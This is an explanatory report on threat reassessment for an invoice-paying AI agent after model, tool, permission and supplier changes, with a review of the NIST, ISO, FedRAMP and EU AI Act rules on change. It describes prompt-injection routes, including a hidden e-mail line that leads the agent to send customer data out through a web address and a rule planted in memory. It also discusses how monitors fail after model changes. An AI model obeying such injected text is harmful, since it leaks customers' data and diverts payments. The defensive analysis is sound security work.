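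| Change | Assumption at risk | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model resists injected instructions as well as the tested version did | Partial: injection threats and every control that depends on the model |
| Edited system prompt | The model still receives the rules that no program enforces | Partial, if the edit affects one of those rules |
| New tool | The assessment covers everything harmful the agent can do | Full if the tool can send, change or pay; partial if it only reads company data |
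| Altered tool description | The agent calls each tool only when the task needs it | Partial |
| Wider permissions | An attacker who steers the agent can only draft payments | Partial; full if the agent can now change one of its own controls |
| New data source | The company knows every place where outsiders' text enters | Full if outsiders can write to the source; otherwise partial |
| Persistent memory | The effects of an attack end with the run | Full for new memory; partial if the agent keeps existing notes for longer |
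| More autonomy or fewer approvals | A person sees a large payment before the money leaves | Partial for a new limit; full if approval disappears |
| New agents | No other system acts on this agent's output | Full, covering both agents |
| New users or purpose | Only accounts payable gives the agent tasks, and every task is an invoice | Full |

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that financial institutions rerun an agent's acceptance tests after every edit to its system prompt. At each run, the harness would also compare a hash of the running prompt with the registered hash and suspend the agent if they differed. Suspension is a sensible response to an unapproved edit. After an approved spelling correction, the company can rerun the tests and leave the threat assessment alone unless the results change.

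The risk from a new data source depends partly on what kind of text it contains. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identical instructions in different parts of an agent's environment. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a documentation file as when it appeared in a code or data file, and the pattern varied between agents. Results from injection tests that used e-mails may therefore not apply to a shared folder of supplier contracts, even if the agent reads both with the same model.

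An attack can persist in an agent's memory even when the model recognises it. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 found a rule planted in its memory files that told it always to recommend a particular credit card. The model warned the user and refused to follow the rule, but it left the user to delete it, so the rule was still there in later sessions.

When a new agent relies on an existing one, neither agent's own assessment covers that dependency. Suppose a second agent begins to forecast the company's cash needs from the invoice agent's notes. A false note can now distort the forecast as well as a payment. Narayanan and Nagaraj keep a map of which agents rely on which, and block every agent downstream of one that fails its tests. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. The design guarantees that outcome, so it isn't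 evidence that blocking prevents harm. But such a map would show the company which agents' assessments to reopen.

### Two harmless changes that open a way out

In January 2027 the company gives the invoice agent web access so that it can check suppliers' tax numbers. The reviewer notes that the agent could send data out of the company by including it in a web address it opens, but accepts the risk because the agent handles little besides invoices. In March another team lets the agent read the customer database, because some suppliers are also customers and the company wants to deduct what they owe from what it pays them. The reviewer approves this because the access is read-only.

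Each decision is defensible, but after March an attacker can use a hidden line in an e-mail to tell the agent to look up customers' names and addresses and then open a URL that contains them.

| Date | Outsiders' text | Customer data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Yes, in e-mails | No | Narrow: the reference field of a payment |
| January | Yes, in e-mails and web pages | No | Wide: any web address |
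| March | Yes, in e-mails and web pages | Yes | Wide: any web address |

The route has three parts, so nobody will find it by examining the database access alone. If the agent has seven tools and data sources and gains an eighth, the addition creates 7 new pairs and 21 new groups of three. A program can list all 28, and a person who knows the system can quickly rule out most of them. Comparing the March system with the last full assessment, made before launch, also helps because it shows the January and March changes together.

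The company can keep both functions by having the harness refuse web requests in any run that has read the customer database. The harness must also stop those runs from saving notes, since a later run with web access could read them and send the data out.

*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a similar accumulation in a sample agent. Leath and Huang's scanning tool reported four medium-severity findings, each a place where one component passed data to another without a check. Any one of them might have seemed acceptable, but together they meant that nothing checked a user's input on its way to the database. Leath and Huang chose the example to demonstrate their own tool, so it doesn't show how common such chains are. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends methods that analyse the system as a whole because of such interactions.

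### What a new model version can change

Detectors that have learned an agent's normal behaviour may stop working when the model changes. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by the model qwen2.5 and then used it on llama3.1, with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it flagged 75 per cent of healthy runs. That rate would give the invoice company about 7,500 false alarms a day. Recalibrating the monitor on llama3.1's healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the new model's failures were not unusually hard to detect.

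The exact checks, on totals and required calls, worked without adjustment after the same change of model. They caught all 110 failures by llama3.1 and flagged none of its 10 healthy runs. Ten runs are too few to judge the false alarm rate, but the result makes sense because a sum is right or wrong regardless of which model produced it. The company's rule about supplier accounts should carry over for the same reason.

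These two models come from different makers, and an update from one supplier may change behaviour less than switching between makers does. Dubey also moved the monitor to a smaller qwen2.5 model, where it again performed at about chance. That result is harder to interpret, because the monitor reached only 0.556 there even after recalibration.

The model's own resistance to injection can change a great deal between versions. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, planted instructions in the files, settings and program outputs that an agent reads while doing technical work on a computer. They tested 19 models, drawing on 56 attack scenarios. Their results include these changes of version:

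| Supplier | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 26.3% of attacks succeeded | GPT-5.4: 12.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 17.6% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview: 41.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 18.5% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 8.4% |

An upgrade can thus halve the attack success rate or more than double it. Differences between suppliers are just as large. Among the newer versions in the table, the rate ranged from 8.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with thousands of attempts against each model, in which the rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

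The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each attack had worked. When they used programs to look for concrete traces instead, the attack success rate was 25.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 19.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, a much smaller improvement. The gap between the two Claude Haiku models almost disappeared, at 9.8 and 8.6 per cent. The two Gemini models faced different numbers of attacks, as did the two Claude Haiku models, which may explain part of the differences between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2 per cent, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

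The company should also treat a new harness like a new model, because the harness can affect whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded in a simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102 succeeded again. Some of the others would probably have failed if repeated in the original harness too, because the same attack doesn't always work twice.

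Such a change could invalidate the invoice company's decision to accept its current risk. The finance director was willing to accept an expected loss of 6,570 euros a year, assuming that 1 per cent of attacks succeed. If an upgrade raised that share by the same proportion as in the Gemini comparison, the expected loss would be about 15,600 euros a year.

Before an upgrade, the company can run the old and new versions on the same saved invoices. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of the difference:

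D = requests whose outcome changes between versions ÷ requests tested

If 12 of 500 saved invoices move between "pay", "hold" and "send to a clerk", D is 2.4 per cent. Somebody should read those 12, since some of the changes may be improvements. The company should also run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on eight invoices, 12 is not much of a change. D does not count an invoice that both versions pay but in different amounts, so the company has to compare amounts and accounts separately.

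Teams often rewrite the system prompt to suit a new model and release both together. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates this the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change alone before combining them. Otherwise, if the agent starts to hold fewer payments, the company won't know which change to reverse.

### Finding changes that nobody reported

All of this assumes that someone tells the company about the change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model suppliers publish. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they receive is the one in the published safety tests. The study measured disclosure, so it doesn't show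 how often suppliers make unannounced changes.

The company should request a fixed version where the supplier offers one. It can also send the same set of test invoices every night and watch D. A single surprising result is weak evidence of a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change, but ordinary variation could have the same effect. If a task normally fails 5 per cent of the time, 20 attempts will more likely than not include at least one failure, but five or more failures would happen by chance in only about one in 400 sets of 20.

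Tools also change without notice. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs called servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed the description, software packages or address they advertised. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change left every identifier the same. Most of these changes are probably harmless, such as a rewritten description. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

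A program can detect many such changes automatically using a manifest, a machine-readable list of what an agent consists of and what it may do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format that includes the model, tools and their permissions, memory, credentials, approval rules, logging, and hashes of the prompts. Every night, the program can build a manifest from the live settings and compare it with the one attached to the last full assessment. On 4 March, part of the comparison might look like this:

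| Field | At the last full assessment | 4 March | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requested | Version of 12 August | Same | None |
| Mailbox tool description | Hash 7f3a | Hash c21e | No approved change matches: read the new text |
| Permissions | Read e-mail and orders; draft payments | The same, plus open web pages and read the customer database | Both approved, but separately: look for a combined route |
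| Approval limit | 1,000 euros | Same | None |

Dutta and Moharir tested the comparison by making 33 changes to the manifests of 13 open-source agents, and their program identified every one. The changes were all in fields the program compares, so the result shows little more than that the software works. A manifest filled in by hand will omit whatever developers forget, so the program should read the live settings. It should also look for agents that have no manifest. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to compare their register of agents periodically with the agents actually running.

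A tool can start behaving differently even when its manifest is accurate and unchanged. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that repeated identical requests to tools on 16 servers. From day 22, seven tools responded differently, although every server's version number stayed the same. Three more appeared to change later, but the measuring equipment was the cause. Some tools should give new answers, such as those that report daily exchange rates. The invoice company can avoid confusing expected changes like these with changes in the tool by requesting the same dummy purchase order from the order system each morning, because that answer should never change.

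*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that rechecking only the tools that have changed often in the past misses some descriptions that need another review. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the description, so that any edit cancels the approval, and also rechecking everything from time to time.

### Triggers outside the system

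A new attack technique can make an assumption fail even when the company's own system hasn't changed, but reassessing after every news story would waste time. Lind can first check whether the technique uses a route that exists in the invoice agent, and whether any control should stop it. If the route exists, the company can plant a harmless version of the attack. A partial reassessment is needed if the attack gets through or if no control was meant to stop it.

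An incident at a similar deployment is useful because it tests specific assumptions. After the theft of Drift's keys, the invoice company could have asked whether its mailbox provider would accept the agent's key from any computer. If nobody knew the answer, the company's threat assessment contained an unchecked assumption.

Repeated alarms can show that the description of normal operation is wrong. Lind may be right to dismiss one mailbox search on the grounds that a supplier changed banks. If she gives the same explanation three times in a month, either suppliers change banks more often than the company assumed or the explanation is wrong. Either possibility justifies reopening the row. If OpenAI had reassessed its test after a second serious alert, it would have done so on 5 July 2026, six days before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face.

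When a control fails a test, the company has to repair it and reassess the risks that rely on it. If the filter for hidden text misses six of 52 planted attacks, every row that relies on the filter was based on too high a recall, so the company has to check whether each remaining risk was still acceptable while the filter was weak. A long-overdue treatment requires the same check, because the assessment assumed that the control would exist by then.

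Unannounced changes by suppliers should also force a fresh threat assessment. The main difference from planned changes is that the agent is already running on the changed component when the company finds out.

### Reviewing by event and by calendar

Suppose the invoice company makes 40 changes a year to its agent and its surroundings. If each change required a full five-day assessment, that would take 200 working days. Staff would soon start copying the previous assessment and changing the date, even for the one change that mattered. Leath and Huang describe a similar problem with automatic scans, where developers stop reading the results if every code change produces a list of all known threats. Their tool therefore shows only the threats that the latest change adds or alters.

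Reassessing threats only after specific events can miss gradual change. If invoices increase by 2 per cent a month, no single increase would count as a change, but after two years each clerk has about 60 per cent more payments to approve. The assumption that clerks read what they approve can gradually stop being true. A scheduled review can catch this, though it may come months late.

The two methods cover each other's gaps, so the company should use both. Microsoft does the same for attack tests, and bases the interval on how risky the agent is and how often it changes. For the invoice agent, a combined rule might be:

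| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Any change or outside event | Compare it with the list of assumptions, which takes about ten minutes |
| It could make an assumption false | Reassess the affected rows, before release if the change is planned |
| It adds a way in, something new to harm or a new purpose, or removes a shared barrier | Carry out a full reassessment |
| Every three months | Compare the live manifest and workload with the last full assessment |
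| After five partial reassessments or 12 months, whichever comes first | Carry out a full reassessment |

If the 40 changes lead to six partial reassessments of one day each and two full ones, the work takes about 17 days a year, plus the quarterly comparisons. The limit of five partial reassessments is meant to catch combinations such as web access and the customer database. No study has established the best numbers, so the company should adjust them to its own experience. A company that changes its agent every day would need to automate the first step.

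Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar grading for model suppliers. A large shift in abilities would require a new evaluation, a smaller measured shift would require updated documentation, and a changed component would require at least a log entry. They warn that suppliers may tune their models to the tests that set the thresholds while behaviour changes elsewhere. Developers inside a company could do the same if they know exactly which changes avoid a review. Someone other than the person who wants the change should therefore make the ten-minute decision and record it. If a year of such decisions never leads to a reassessment, the check has probably become a formality as well.

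### What to do after a trigger

**The first step is to limit the agent.** For a planned upgrade, this means keeping the old version in service while testing the new one. For an unplanned change, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends being able to return to a known good version and automatically limiting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Narayanan and Nagaraj go further and would suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes, with no exceptions for the two higher levels of risk.

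That may suit an agent that trades securities, but stopping the invoice agent would delay thousands of payments, and clerks couldn't realistically handle them all. If the company can't return to the old version, it could block web access and new notes, and have a clerk handle only payments to recently added accounts. If the nightly tests show that the agent has started to obey planted instructions, the company should stop it despite the delays.

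The owner of each affected row then reassesses the threat by checking whether it is more likely or more harmful than before, and the person who accepted the remaining risk decides whether to accept it again. The company attaches a new manifest to the result, to serve as the baseline for later comparisons.

**After a model change, a company should retest its controls, including those that did not change.** A control that protects one model can make another easier to attack. Nguyen and colleagues tried rewording outside text before the agent read it, to break up injected instructions. On a set of attacks chosen because they often worked, this lowered the average success rate across five models by 16.3 percentage points. But it raised the rate by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. If a company switched from a model that benefits to one of those two, keeping the control would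 make its agent slightly easier to attack.

**The baseline reset should come last.** A learned monitor needs healthy runs from the new configuration. Dubey's monitor takes less than two seconds to fit, so collecting the runs is the slow part. The invoice agent does 500 runs in little more than an hour, but those would all come from one part of one day and might be very different from runs at the end of the month.

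Daily counts take even longer to establish a new average. If held drafts average about 10 a day and occur independently, five days of data give the new average to within about 2.8 drafts, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty days narrow this to about 1.1. Until the company has enough data, it has to depend more on exact checks and clerks.

How the company sets the new alarm threshold also matters. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a monitor that compares the average of 500 baseline runs with the average of the latest 100. They first set its threshold by splitting the baseline in half and measuring how much the halves differed. With that threshold, the monitor flagged healthy agents about 90 per cent of the time, because an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250. When they set the threshold using samples of 500 and 100 runs, as in actual use, the false alarm rate fell to the intended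 5 per cent.

A new baseline can also make an attack look normal. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend that people read at least a tenth of the baseline runs, which is 50 out of 500. The company should do this and keep the old baseline for comparison. If held drafts rise from an average of 10 a day to 13 after an upgrade, Lind has to find out where the extra three come from before she accepts 13 as normal.

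## What do standards and laws count as a change that matters?

The invoice company chose its own test, which is whether a change could make an assumption false. Some organisations must also follow outside rules, many of which depend on a single adjective. American and international standards call for a new risk assessment after a "significant" change. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial" modification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements.

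| Rule | Who has to follow it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-37 and SP 800-53 | US federal agencies and those who run systems for them | In force; voluntary for everyone else |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want a certificate or have agreed to comply in a contract | Current and voluntary |
| FedRAMP's change rules | Cloud providers with FedRAMP certification | Binding since July on new applicants by the newer route, called 20x; on others from January 2027, with a grace period |
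| AI Act, substantial modification and Article 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Practical effect from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI | Formally applicable since August 2026, but with little to apply to yet |

Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The invoice company is both, because it built its agent for its own use. But the Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply to the company, because paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. The American rules don't bind it either. It would have to follow the ISO standards only if it wanted a certificate or a customer insisted.

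### Significant changes in the NIST and ISO standards

SP 800-37, NIST's guide to managing risk, defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". FedRAMP has adopted this wording. Under SP 800-37, the official who authorised a system may have to reauthorise it when the authorisation expires (time-driven) or after something that may have altered the risk (event-driven), such as new information about threats, a rise in the number of weaknesses found by monitoring, or a significant change to the system. An agency that monitors well enough can drop the expiry date and review the authorisation continuously.

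The guide's examples of significant changes include an upgraded application and a modified security control, but only when they are likely to affect security. Someone therefore has to assess how an upgrade is likely to affect security before deciding whether it counts.

Control CM-4 in SP 800-53 covers that step and requires agencies to analyse a change before they make it. RA-3 requires them to update the risk assessment at a frequency they choose, and when the system, its surroundings or other relevant conditions change significantly. If a supplier replaces a model without notice, the agency can't do the CM-4 analysis beforehand. It would have to discover the replacement through the continuous monitoring that CA-7 requires, and then update the risk assessment under RA-3.

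These controls apply to any computer system. NIST is planning versions for AI, called overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. In August 2025, NIST proposed separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. On 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases, and the only detailed outline was for predictive AI. NIST changed the name that day because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Until the overlays for agents appear, each agency has to decide for itself whether something like an edited tool description is a significant change.

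Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to assess risks at planned intervals, or when significant changes are proposed or occur. This covers both an upgrade the company is planning and a change it discovers afterwards. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, has nearly the same rule, and also requires organisations to assess an AI system's effects on people and society at such times.

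Neither standard gives a threshold for "significant", so the organisation needs its own criteria. If the invoice company counted only projects above 50,000 euros as significant, it would miss an increase in its approval limit, because raising the limit costs nothing. An auditor might object to that criterion but couldn't point to a better one in either standard.

### FedRAMP's categories

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires cloud providers to sort each significant change into one of four categories and record how they decided.

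| Category | Typical features | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Change of certification class | The service moves to a different class | Get a new assessment |
| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance, such as ordinary patches | No formal notification |
| Transformative | Alters the service's risk profile, or needs major new design work or extensive new security documents | Notify customers 30 and 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing, and within 5 after verifying the result |
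| Adaptive | Any other significant change | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |

Two of FedRAMP's examples concern AI. Adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it doesn't expose federal customers' data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects those data differently, for instance by training on them, is a transformative change.

This distinction depends on where the data go, so it could miss a change in how easily outsiders can manipulate the model. An upgrade can more than double the success rate of injected instructions while all the data stay within the same service. If the provider classified such an upgrade as adaptive, customers might not hear of it until ten business days after it was finished, and the invoice agent does about 140,000 runs in that time. The provider must analyse the security impact and report any new risks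 it finds, but it may miss this one if it doesn't test for injection.

Providers used to need the government's permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced a move from permission to notification and criticized the old process for encouraging companies to build separate government versions of their services. Notification lets improvements reach agencies sooner, but agencies can no longer refuse a change in advance. FedRAMP can still require advance approval from a provider that is under a corrective action plan. In an emergency, providers may make even a transformative change first and supply the notices and assessment afterwards.

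### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The initial conformity assessment must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include human oversight, accuracy and robustness, or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed.

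The system then needs a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires this even if the current deployer keeps using the system. The provider may not have to repeat everything, though. Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not redo tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This resembles the invoice company's partial reassessment.

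The Act is inconsistent about how certain the effect on compliance has to be. The definition requires that the change actually affects compliance, while Recital 128 refers to a change that "may affect" it. Under the recital's wording, a provider would have to act on a reasonable doubt, whereas under the definition it could first test whether the doubt is justified. Recitals help to interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the definition should prevail. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

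A new purpose can matter even if nobody changes the software. If the invoice company began using its agent to rate the clerks' performance, the agent would probably fall into the high-risk category of employment, and the company would then have to meet the provider's obligations. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI also cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Schnurr finds it much less clear who is responsible when an agent enters a high-risk area without anyone having decided to use it there.

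Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has a similar definition for products with digital elements, and the draft guidance on it is closer to a threat assessment. According to Schnurr, the questions in the guidance are whether a software update gives attackers a new way in, makes new kinds of attack possible, or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. These questions would work well for the invoice agent, although the guidance covers only cybersecurity and doesn't govern how the AI Act is interpreted.

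### Monitoring duties and the new dates

Article 72 makes providers responsible for monitoring high-risk systems after release. According to SpringLex's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), they must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. Some of the data may come from deployers.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents. A fall in a filter's recall might not count as such a risk or as a serious incident, so a deployer could comply with the Act and still miss early signs that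 a control is weakening.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules on classification, the technical requirements and the duties in Article 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the definition of substantial modification.

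They did not postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* records the article's monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that determine which of those systems are high-risk, and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check, don't apply for another two years. It is unclear what a provider has to do in the meantime. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027.

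The Act also generally exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, until the system's design changes significantly. The original Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

This exemption spares companies from reassessing systems that haven't changed, but it makes the first major update unusually expensive. A company with an old recruitment agent might keep an outdated model to avoid having to comply with the Act, even if a newer model resisted attacks better.

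### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43, a system that continues to learn after release doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and included in the technical documentation. For example, a system that adjusts itself to user feedback within assessed limits doesn't need a new assessment after each adjustment.

A new version of the invoice agent's model doesn't fit this exemption easily, because the supplier trains the new model and the company installs it, so the agent isn't learning by itself. The definition of substantial modification may offer a wider exemption, since it excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. Schnurr treats a supplier replacing the underlying model as an open case that depends on what the provider anticipated.

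The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

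The important difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device changes, whereas for most of the AI Act's listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider may therefore be the only one to judge whether its plan is too broad. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the original assessment.

A provider that plans changes in advance can release improvements quickly. It also has to set the pass mark before it knows the results, which makes a disappointing test harder to excuse. Schnurr wants to keep routine updates outside the substantial-modification rules, because otherwise companies may avoid improving their systems. His concern is reasonable, although his paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from this interpretation of the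 rules.

The invoice company can't predict what its supplier will change, but it can plan the tests. Suppose it plans to send 300 planted invoices through the complete agent and permit a new model version if none leads to a false payment. A pass would rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. However, the test would reject a version that fails on one attack in 500 about 45 per cent of the time. With 775 planted invoices and up to three failures allowed, a pass would give the same confidence, and the version that fails on one attack in 500 would pass about 93 per cent of the time.

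Such a plan covers only what its tests measure. A new model might pass every test and still write notes that mislead the agent that forecasts the company's cash needs. Schnurr gives a similar example of a hypothetical hospital where a planned update makes one system's risk scores more accurate. Two other systems rely on those scores and may now receive values outside the range for which their makers validated those systems. The combination could become less safe even if each system complies with the Act.

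The company also needs to know about updates. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the 2026 amendments allow fines for breaches. The article doesn't specifically mention notice of model updates, so a provider should have that written into the agreement.

### Three changes to the invoice agent

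The table applies the rules to a new model version, a new tool that sends instant payments, and an increase in the approval limit from 1,000 to 5,000 euros. It applies each rule as if it bound the company, so the agent counts as a certified cloud service under FedRAMP and as a high-risk system under the AI Act.

| Rule | New model version | New payment tool | Higher approval limit |
|---|---|---|---|
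| NIST | Analyse before installing. **Unclear** whether it is significant until tests show the effect on security | Analyse first; almost certainly significant | Analyse first; probably significant, because it weakens a control |
| ISO | **Unclear:** depends on the company's criteria | Significant under any sensible criteria | **Unclear:** depends on the company's criteria |
| FedRAMP | Probably adaptive if no new service receives customers' data | Transformative if it brings in a new outside service that handles customers' data differently; otherwise **unclear** | **Unclear:** alters the risk profile but needs no major project |
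| AI Act | **Unclear**, unless the original assessment planned for it | Probably substantial if unplanned, because it may affect robustness and human oversight | **Unclear:** may affect human oversight, unless the original assessment allowed for a higher limit |

The new payment tool is the easiest to classify because it visibly adds something the agent can do. The higher limit is harder because it only changes a setting. Schnurr discusses a comparable case in which a personnel department lowers the cut-off score for job applicants through the supplier's settings page. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. He suggests official guidance should cover changes to safety thresholds and human oversight as well as technical changes.

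None of these rules specifies how many small changes together require a new assessment. If the company raised the limit from 1,000 to 5,000 euros in eight steps of 500, no single change would be large. For the AI Act, Schnurr proposes checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would mean more work for providers. The invoice company's rule of a full reassessment after five partial ones would catch the eight increases only if someone had counted each as a partial reassessment. Its quarterly comparison with the last full assessment is more reliable because it would show the whole increase.
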